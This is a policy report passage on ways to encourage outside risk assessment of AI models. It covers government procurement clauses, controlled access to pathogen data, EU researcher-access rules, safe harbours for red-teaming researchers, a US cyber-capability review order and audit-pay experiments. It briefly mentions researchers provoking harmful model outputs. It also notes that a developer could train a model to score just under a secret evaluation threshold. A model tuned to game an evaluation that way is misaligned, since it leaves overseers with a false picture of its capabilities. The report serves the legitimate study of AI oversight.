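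In June GSA dropped the ban on refusals but kept the government's right to test. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that the government could still test without notice. It would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as grounds for action against the supplier. Suppliers would have to ensure compliance with the principles on unbiased AI, rather than just make "commercial efforts" to comply. In return, they would get a written warning and a chance to fix the fault before termination. Crowell & Moring add that suppliers would no longer have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. This protects legitimate secrets but also rules out white-box access.

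The June text also allowed self-attestation. A company selling someone else's model had to take care in choosing and overseeing the firms behind it. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), it could do this by passing the clause's terms down to those firms or by having them attest that they met the requirements.

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause keeps the government's right to test almost unchanged, including the phrase about ideological content. Under the March version, suppliers "must provide" the tools and interfaces for testing, but the final clause requires only best efforts (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The government can now suspend use at any time, and the clause does not mention waiting for a repair. Will also reports that a supplier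 owes at most 25% of the affected order's value for removing the system after termination for cause. A requirement to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity has replaced the list of principles on unbiased AI, but suppliers must still give agencies documents and testing methods related to those principles on request (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

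The March draft of GSA's AI contract clause did not require an outside assessor. Detailed law-firm summaries of the later texts list no such requirement either, and the firms would probably have mentioned one, given what it would cost their clients. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a supplier shows compliance with the final clause by passing the terms to its subcontractors, collecting their attestations and documenting its own due diligence, so all the evidence comes from within the supply chain.

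The government counts as a third party, so the clause would produce a good deal of third-party assessment if agencies used their testing right often and well. They could also hire specialists to run the tests, since both drafts let authorised contractors use the system. But the clause allows agencies to test without requiring them to. And because automated tests of a deployed product are black-box tests, they are better suited to assessing bias and factual accuracy than hidden abilities or the developer's own conduct.

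### Who answers for a model that someone else built

Many firms that sell AI to the US government did not build the model inside the product. A rule that binds only the seller may therefore miss the company that knows most about the risks. The March draft made the seller responsible for every provider that supplied it. Ward & Berry objected that sellers usually cannot see a developer's training data or methods, so they could not practically verify them independently.

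Other suppliers made the same complaint about the June text. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how another company's model behaves. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, told GSA that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force developers to disclose intermediate steps. The chip maker Nvidia had the opposite worry, that duties would fall on publishers of open models who never see government data. PSC, another contractors' association, said the duties that the June text passed down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable (PSC, 2026).

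Under GSA's final clause, the terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA largely agreed with Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, who wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This rule makes sense for protecting data, since a company that never receives a file cannot leak it, but it is poorly suited to risk assessment. If a seller runs a licensed model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data, so the clause would seem not to cover it, even though only the developer can say how it trained the model and which dangerous abilities it found.

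The same gap affects updates. Under the final clause, suppliers are to use reasonable efforts to give agencies a new model alongside the old one before a switch, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. But according to Zava, if an outside developer controls the retirement date, the seller need only pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. The time an agency has for testing then depends on the developer's timetable.

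### Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to compulsory outside review. It covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The department responsible for the system completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. From the second level up, the department must arrange a peer review before launch and publish either the review or a plain-language summary. At the highest level, it must use at least two reviewers. Reviewers can be academics, experts from another public body, researchers at a non-profit organisation or a specialist contractor.

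The directive also requires a department that licenses proprietary software to keep the right to test it and to have outsiders audit it. A supplier that wants the contract must therefore accept that its software may be audited, even though it does not commission the audit. The main weakness is that the department chooses the reviewer and usually wants the system to launch. Publishing the review helps because other experts can then judge it. Reviews under the directive also cover one use of a system at a time, so they would do little to uncover dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model.

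The EU has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, most recently in March 2025. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. The full version requires the supplier to run a risk management system, supply technical documentation and cooperate with audits by the buyer or someone acting for it. The clauses are voluntary, so a buyer can delete the audit article. A small buyer that keeps it gets a workable right to audit without having to draft one.

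The UK's procurement policy note PPN 017, from February 2025, is much less demanding. It gives central government buyers optional questions about whether a supplier used AI to write its bid and whether it will use AI to deliver the service. The note does not require anyone outside to check the supplier's answers, and it does not make a purchase depend on the findings of the UK AI Security Institute.

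| Rule | Who must assess | Proof that counts | Who may check | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US M-24-10 and M-24-18 (2024, replaced) | The agency, for uses affecting rights or safety | Agency tests, vendor's results or third-party evaluations | The agency or outsiders acting for it | Agency stops using the system |
| US M-25-21 and M-25-22 (2025) | The agency, for high-impact uses | Agency tests, or the supplier's results on agency data | The agency | Agency stops the use unless it grants a waiver |
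| US M-26-04 (2025) | Nobody outside the supplier | Supplier's policies, system card and user guidance | The agency | Contract may end, with removal costs for the supplier |
| GSA clause (October 2026) | Nobody; the government may test | Attestations, contract terms passed down, due diligence records | The government | Suspension or termination; removal costs up to 25% of the order |
| Canada's directive | The department, plus outside reviewers from level two | Impact assessment and published peer review | The department or outsiders it authorises | The department must correct the problem |
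| EU model clauses (voluntary) | The supplier | Technical documentation and risk records | The buyer or someone acting for it | Whatever remedies the contract provides |
| UK PPN 017 (optional questions) | Nobody | Supplier's answers | The buyer | The note sets no penalty |

### The case for requiring audits of suppliers

Brundage and colleagues want governments to go further and require frontier AI audits of suppliers, most strictly in health and defence. The buyer would specify the level of assurance, the risks the audit must cover and the accreditation the auditor must hold. They also want governments to require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give insurers their own reason to want good audits.

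Such a rule would fill the largest gap in the current rules, which is that an agency receiving a system card cannot check whether it is accurate. An auditor with access to the supplier's internal records could do so. If the first audits found serious problems, legislators would have better grounds for deciding whether to require audits more widely.

The rule's influence depends on how much companies want the government's business. Will reports that several warned GSA in their comments that they might pursue government contracts elsewhere. That is weak evidence of what they would do, since a supplier loses nothing by threatening to leave while the terms are still open. But GSA did soften many duties between June and October, after receiving more than 75 comments. It kept its right to run tests, even though ACT (2026), a trade association, had complained that GSA's way of evaluating adherence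 to the principles on unbiased AI left companies open to arbitrary termination. An audit requirement would cost suppliers far more than occasional tests, so they would probably fight it harder. The threat to leave is also more credible from a large developer with many private customers than from a firm that depends on government work.

Small suppliers have a different problem, because an audit costs about the same whether the contract is large or small. The cheapest frontier audit costs roughly $300,000. A firm with no chance of winning without an audit and a 30% chance with one would need contracts that promise more than $1 million in profit to justify that fee, even ignoring the risk of a damaging finding. A developer with billions in revenue would hardly notice it. But most small suppliers build on a large developer's model, and it would make little sense for each of them to pay for a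 separate audit of that model. A government could require one audit of the developer and let every seller of the model rely on the report. Small suppliers would then have to show only that their own additions are safe. This would also reach the developers that GSA's final clause may miss.

Timing is harder to fix because even a limited frontier audit takes weeks to a few months, while GSA's evaluation window for a minor new version is 15 days. Requiring a new audit for every version would often leave agencies running outdated models, which may have security faults of their own, but a single audit covering all later versions could soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusions should expire when their assumptions no longer hold, with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between. A purchasing rule could adopt this approach by listing the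 changes that require a new review, such as additional training or the removal of a filter.

Purchasing offices also need someone who can interpret the results. Zava, a blogger, advises private buyers to prepare their own test cases before they negotiate, and writes, "Without your own suite, an evaluation window is just a countdown." A purchasing office without technical staff would struggle to prepare such tests, or to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. M-24-18 acknowledged that the vendor is sometimes best equipped to monitor a system, though the agency still had to oversee it. City and state governments have even fewer specialists, and some use the GovAI Coalition's factsheet, on which suppliers describe their own systems. Accreditation would help, since an office could check an auditor's credentials without judging the work, but the office would then depend on the accreditor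 to remove bad auditors.

These limits favour starting with one reusable audit of each developer whose model an agency plans to use in health or defence. The audit can examine things the government's own tests can't, but the government would still keep those tests to catch changes to the product after the audit. Most other purchases probably don't justify the expense.

### Buying power used for other aims

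Governments can use purchasing rules to make suppliers remove safeguards as well as to make them prove their systems are safe. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls this the government's "very public breakup" with the company. In March the General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft clause that included a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and a ban on refusals.

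The dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model, and a risk assessment would not have settled it. The final GSA clause omits those two terms, but some of the same concern remains. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that testing for bias is reasonable, but that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. An official could use a legitimate testing right to punish a supplier for the political slant of its model's answers, and the results would be hard to contest while the benchmarks stayed secret.

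A federal appeals court has since backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests the decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Such a supplier would also hesitate to publish an outside assessment that found its model unfit for a use the department wanted.

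## Access to data and models in exchange for risk assessment

A developer that does not want government contracts may still need data it cannot collect itself, and whoever holds that data can require a risk assessment in exchange for access. Rules and promises that open a company's own data or models instead give assessors the means to examine a system, even if the developer gains nothing from it.

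The most detailed plans for setting conditions on access to data concern biology. Some AI models learn from DNA and protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. An ability that helps a vaccine designer could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the researchers behind one plan warn that developers often release such models "without conducting basic safety assessments".

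### Five levels of pathogen data

In February 2026, a group including the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield and the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu proposed in the journal *Science* that governments sort new pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the types of data and the controls at each level.

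| Level | Data | Condition of access | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Stated purpose, automated risk score, activity logs |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity | As above, plus hardware keys and monitoring across institutions |
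| BDL-3 | Data linking viruses that infect humans to transmissibility, severity, immune evasion or resistance to treatment | Approval of the specific use | As above, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance | As above, plus facial recognition and records of the data's origin |

A limited form of risk assessment begins at BDL-1, where software scores a planned use before it runs. The score reflects, for instance, how closely a sequence resembles a controlled one and the level of trust assigned to the user. A high score stops the work or sends it to a human reviewer. From BDL-3 upwards, the user also needs approval for the specific project. Both checks cover only the request, so a developer could pass them without anyone examining the AI model it later builds.

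A company might request BDL-3 data, such as laboratory measurements linking mutations to immune evasion, to train a model that predicts which variants of a human virus will escape existing vaccines. The laboratory that made the measurements would have classified them before it began collecting, and a local or regional committee would have checked the classification. The data would be held in a trusted research environment, a secure system where users can run their code on the data but cannot download the records. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Pannu says universities or research collaborations should set up these systems to government standards, because many researchers have been unhappy with government-run ones.

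The company tells the repository what model it intends to build, with which data and for what purpose. It proves its staff's identities and signs an agreement that limits them to the approved project. Bloomfield and colleagues want a guaranteed deadline for the decision and an appeal to a neutral body. They have in mind the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and whose refusals are hard to challenge. Once approved, the company trains its model on isolated machines. The system records each job and monitors for unusual behaviour, and decoy records planted among the real ones help to expose a thief.

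Bloomfield and colleagues propose checks on the model itself only when a developer wants to take it out of the environment. They would bar developers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous content. They also suggest that the environment's operator could specify safety evaluations that a developer must complete before extracting a model, but they do not say who should run them. If developers can run these evaluations themselves, the plan will produce more first-party testing but no third-party assessment.

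Naming an outside evaluator at that point would be a small change with a large effect. By then the company has paid for the training and badly wants its model, so even an expensive assessment would be worth buying. But companies would anticipate this, and some would look for other data instead.

How many would do so depends on whether other data are good enough. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and Pannu, who worked on it, says its performance on the relevant viral tasks was "effectively random". The developer of the protein model ESM3 trained it with and without viral data and found that it performed clearly worse without them. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, which made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. So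 developers need this kind of data, but the last experiment also shows that someone else can undo a careful developer's omission by training the model on additional data.

### What public data holders require now

The data levels are only a proposal, and they would need an independent Pathogen Data Board, which Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create, and public money for secure computing on the scale that AI training requires. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a broader system that would give researchers one set of credentials for all kinds of federal biological data, with tighter controls on a small sensitive part. Congress has not legislated for the national data network that Judd's plan builds on.

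Existing access conditions mostly involve checks on people. NIH's All of Us programme, which has enrolled more than 750,000 volunteers, sets conditions for researchers but does not require tests of their AI systems. Researchers can see aggregate data after they click to accept an agreement. Before giving them access to individual records, the programme verifies their institution, requires ethics training and has them sign a data-use agreement. They must then analyse the records on a platform from which they cannot download the data.

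NIH restricts the sharing of generative AI models trained on controlled human genomic data, and it offers no way to earn permission through assessment. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) allows approved researchers to train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they must not keep it after the project closes. These limits address the concern that a model may memorise parts of its training data and reveal them later.

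A developer therefore gains nothing under this rule by hiring an outsider to show that its model does not leak training data. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH called the restriction a temporary pause and asked how researchers could reduce leakage. In December 2025 NIH (2025) also proposed common rules on which human data need controlled access. If NIH's promised guidance allowed release after an independent leakage test, developers would have an incentive to get their models assessed. The test would be fairly well defined because privacy researchers already have methods for trying to extract training data from a model, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a biological model is safe.

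### Cheap computing for developers who comply

In January 2026, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which covers controlling access to the tools instead of the data behind them. The framework sorts tools into four risk levels. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level. At the third level, users who want the full model must show why they need it and prove their identity and a link to the scientific community. Access through an API requires less proof, because the developer keeps control of the model and can monitor its use.

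An example at the third level is a model that redesigns a harmless virus used in gene therapy so that it evades patients' immunity. The developer would consider how someone might misuse the model and whether it has features that raise the risk, such as training on new laboratory data or the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature. Carter and Butchello would prefer biosecurity experts to help with this assessment, but they accept that many developers cannot get such help. Most developers would therefore rate their own tools, and a low rating would spare them from having to check users.

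As an incentive, funders would offer free or cheap computing to host the models of developers who follow the rules. This helps a laboratory that already wants to control access but cannot afford to. It is a weaker incentive for one that would otherwise post its model online, because hosting sites will often store the files for free, so the subsidy would mainly cover a cost created by managing access.

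*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic who sits on promotion committees, warns that most such committees would give no credit for a tool with restricted access, and have only recently begun to give it for openly released software. Scientific journals also often require open release. If journals accepted managed access but required a risk assessment with it, they could offer academics publication, which academics value more than computing time. Leading medical journals used similar leverage in 2005, when they began refusing papers on clinical trials that had not been registered in advance.

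Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews and a workshop, and drew lessons from six cases in which organisations had introduced or considered managed access. These sources are good evidence of practical obstacles, such as legal fees and the staff time needed to verify users, but not of how many developers would change their plans in return for cheap computing, because no funder had yet tried the offer on the framework's terms.

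### Objections to restricting data

Much of the sensitive data is already public. Judd notes that US rules on the most dangerous pathogens govern possession of the organisms, while many of their genetic sequences are freely available in the GenBank database. Bloomfield and colleagues reply by limiting their plan to new data. They expect the greatest danger to come from laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a virus, which are expensive to produce and still scarce. Their reply depends on this expectation, which they admit may be wrong. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will spread, and if they keep improving, control over new measurements will matter less. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports similar doubts among experts, who note that design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

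Restrictions also burden legitimate research. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) says that restricting "large swaths of data" is impractical and more likely to hinder research. The data levels would restrict much less. Pannu thinks that about 99% of biological data would stay open and that the top two levels might affect a few dozen laboratories at most. She says, however, that no figures support the 99% estimate and that little is known about private laboratories.

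The burden would be heaviest during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that researchers shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020 and that vaccine makers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the laboratory data they used might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. The *Science* proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions in an outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exception that a panel could later withdraw would work better.

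National rules also don't apply abroad, so if one country restricts its data and another publishes the same kind, a developer can use the second country's. Even within the US, a condition attached to NIH grants would not cover companies that take no grants, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want a law covering all scientists. They expect other countries to follow because no country benefits from the spread of these abilities. Pannu makes a similar argument about China. Governments do share an interest in avoiding pandemics, but each also has an interest in leaving the burden of the controls to others, which neither argument rules out.

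These objections weaken the case for data controls as a barrier against determined attackers more than the case for using them as an incentive for assessment. A reputable company that needs high-quality data, with clear legal rights to use them, will often accept conditions that a criminal would evade. But this incentive will reach the companies most willing to be careful, and won't affect anyone satisfied with the data already online.

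### Platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with outside researchers. A researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or the spread of illegal content, or the platform's efforts to reduce them.

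If the regulator approves the project, it orders the platform to supply the data. The platform then has 15 days to request changes because it does not have the data or because sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides on the request. This process takes the choice of assessor and the scope of the data request away from the company, which few arrangements for AI models do.

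The detailed rules for internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025. Early enforcement concerned a simpler duty to let researchers collect data that are already public on the platform. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. In December it fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine shows that the Commission will act against a company that refuses access, but not that researchers will then obtain usable data or that platforms will become safer.

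Article 40 gives outsiders only limited insight into AI. It can help researchers study a chatbot built into a large platform, but it places no duty on a developer that runs no designated service. A chatbot can itself be designated if enough people use it to search the web. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold. Even so, the law's definition of systemic risk is better suited to studying a service's effects on its users than to testing whether a model could help build a weapon.

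### External evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers those tests more directly. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

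The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Besides testing such a model themselves, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been through the process. The developer can also skip it if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

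The first exception is sensible for minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison. If it wrongly concludes that a new model is no more dangerous, it will also go without the outside evaluator most likely to correct the mistake. The second exception could excuse a half-hearted search, since a developer that offers low fees, short deadlines or poor access may well find no willing evaluators. The EU's AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the terms of the call and evaluators' stated reasons for declining.

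After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories still set the criteria for selecting evaluators, and access can be more limited than promised, as METR found when it could not query the model at the centre of its investigation at OpenAI. Several signatories used outside testers before the Code existed, so a rise in reported evaluations after 2025 would not by itself show that the Code caused it.

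### Safe harbours for independent researchers

Researchers who test AI models without the developer's invitation risk account bans and lawsuits, because their tests often involve trying to provoke harmful behaviour, which terms of service often forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). For legal protection, developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing their findings. For technical protection, developers would safeguard researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers or by giving suspended researchers an independent appeal.

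Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and account suspension. They cannot finish a test if they are locked out of the product, and they may decide not to publish if they fear a legal claim. Neither protection gives access to anything beyond the public product, so safe harbours will produce more black-box testing and little else. They also burden companies, which must distinguish a researcher asking for dangerous instructions from a criminal asking for the same thing.

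Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. Several developers already protected people who report conventional security flaws, though these policies often excluded harmful answers from the model. Signatories to the EU Code go further by promising not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, including not disrupting the service, not misusing personal data and not threatening the company with their findings. A signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the promise is aimed at evaluators working under the Code's terms, so a student testing a chatbot at home cannot safely assume that it applies.

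In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt for its own systems, so researchers don't have to compare dozens of policies. Researchers in the US still depend largely on each company's promise of safe harbour, because in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks for people testing generative AI.

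### Executive Order 14409 and its trusted partners

In the US, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine powerful models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a voluntary partnership to find and fix software vulnerabilities, in which the order encourages but does not require early access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that says the order must not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

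The process starts with a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. According to Tom's Hardware, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold in consultation with the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A developer can ask the government whether its model crosses that threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". If it is, the order asks the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the two choose together. The stated aim of this early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). An electricity company, for example, could use the model to find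 and repair flaws in its own systems before criminals had a model as good.

LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. PBS says that 30 days was shorter than some in the industry had expected and that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that public release can still be delayed by more than 30 days because the partners usually get the model first. If the government takes its full 30 days and the partners then have three weeks, the public waits about seven weeks.

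Developers get no guaranteed reward for taking part in the review. The law firm Steptoe suggests that they may face less regulatory scrutiny or sell to the government more quickly, but this is a guess about how agencies will behave. A more certain benefit is learning what a well-informed attacker could do with the model. The review is a third-party assessment, but it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous in other ways. Developers also remain free to release a model that crosses the threshold.

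The main criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. Secrecy makes this problem worse, though it also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just under the threshold. The order is in force, but outsiders will struggle to count the reviews or judge their accuracy unless developers or agencies choose to disclose them.

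The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. They have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they do not depend on developers for money. But the Defense Department would designate them, and the NSA is part of that department, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the companies. An assessor answering to Congress would be a stronger check, though it would take longer to set up.

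The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order does not define. This would be easier, because listing the functions and security standards that qualify a company for early access would not reveal anything about the benchmark. Without published criteria, a company that the government turns down cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked political connections.

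## Experiments on auditors' pay and on contests

Even an assessor with full access may write a lenient report for a company that chose and paid them. The best evidence that changing how assessors are paid can prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers and the pollution regulator changed how auditors were hired and paid, then compared their reports with independent measurements.

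### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The plant hires and pays a certified firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. On paper, the regulator can decertify a dishonest auditor and cut off the electricity of a plant that submits no audit. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the visits and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had not taken.

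Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
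- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

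Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the usual system, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

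| Outcome | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that filed an audit, first year | 74% | 70% |
| Plants that filed an audit, second year | 64% | 70% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings within the limit about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |

The reform made the audits much more accurate, cutting false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. The reform did not lead more plants to file audits, as the differences in filing are small enough to be chance.

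Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth of readings, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The size of the fall also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

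The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Accurate audits therefore gave plants little reason to clean up unless they were among the worst polluters.

### Which of the four changes did the work

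The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual reforms, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. With only 473 plants, groups for testing the reforms separately would have been too small to compare. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the reforms to fail on their own. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business despite the re-checks. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

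The bonuses began a year later than the other reforms, which gives some evidence of their effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling as plants cleaned up, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses started. This suggests that auditors became more honest, but the bonuses may not be the only reason, because the number of audit firms working under the reformed system also rose from 18 to 27 between the two years.

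The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. Towards the end of the study, auditors under the usual system reported more accurately if one of their readings had recently been re-checked. Copying only one of the four changes may not reproduce the Gujarat result, and paying auditors more, the easiest change to copy, is the least likely to work alone.

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, isolated a question that the Gujarat experiment left open. They ran laboratory markets that differed in who could hire and fire the auditor, and counted violations of independence directly, which is rarely possible in real audits. Giving that power to investors instead of managers reduced the violations. Who chooses the auditor therefore seems to matter even without re-checks or bonuses. But participants in a laboratory market have no friendships or careers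 to protect. Investors also lose money when an auditor misleads them. Business customers of an AI developer have a similar interest in honest reports about faults that would hurt them, but much less interest in reports about dangers that fall mainly on strangers.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, want Congress to set up the clearinghouse because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken federal agencies' capacity for neutral technical oversight.

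This resembles two of the four Gujarat changes, since someone other than the company picks the auditor and the industry as a whole pays. However, neutral assignment need not be random. The four main recommendations do not mention re-checks or pay for accuracy, though government oversight of the auditors could include re-checks.

A bigger difference is that developers could stay out. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit audits, yet about 30% did not file one in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues suspected that these included especially dirty plants. An opt-in clearinghouse could similarly end up with accurate reports on only the careful companies. A purchasing rule that accepted only audits arranged by the clearinghouse would help by making it costly to stay out. It would also give bad findings a consequence, which the Gujarat results suggest is necessary for companies to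 act on them.

### How far a smokestack resembles an AI model

The Gujarat re-checks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks, and report it in the same unit. The particle limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so anyone could see whether a reading exceeded it. An auditor's accuracy score was the average gap between the two sets of readings, adjusted for how much each pollutant normally varies.

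Some AI evaluations are almost as easy to repeat. If a developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, a second assessor can run the same questions on it and compare the scores. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme of standardised, independent evaluations on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A clearinghouse could re-check these evaluations much as the colleges re-checked chimneys.

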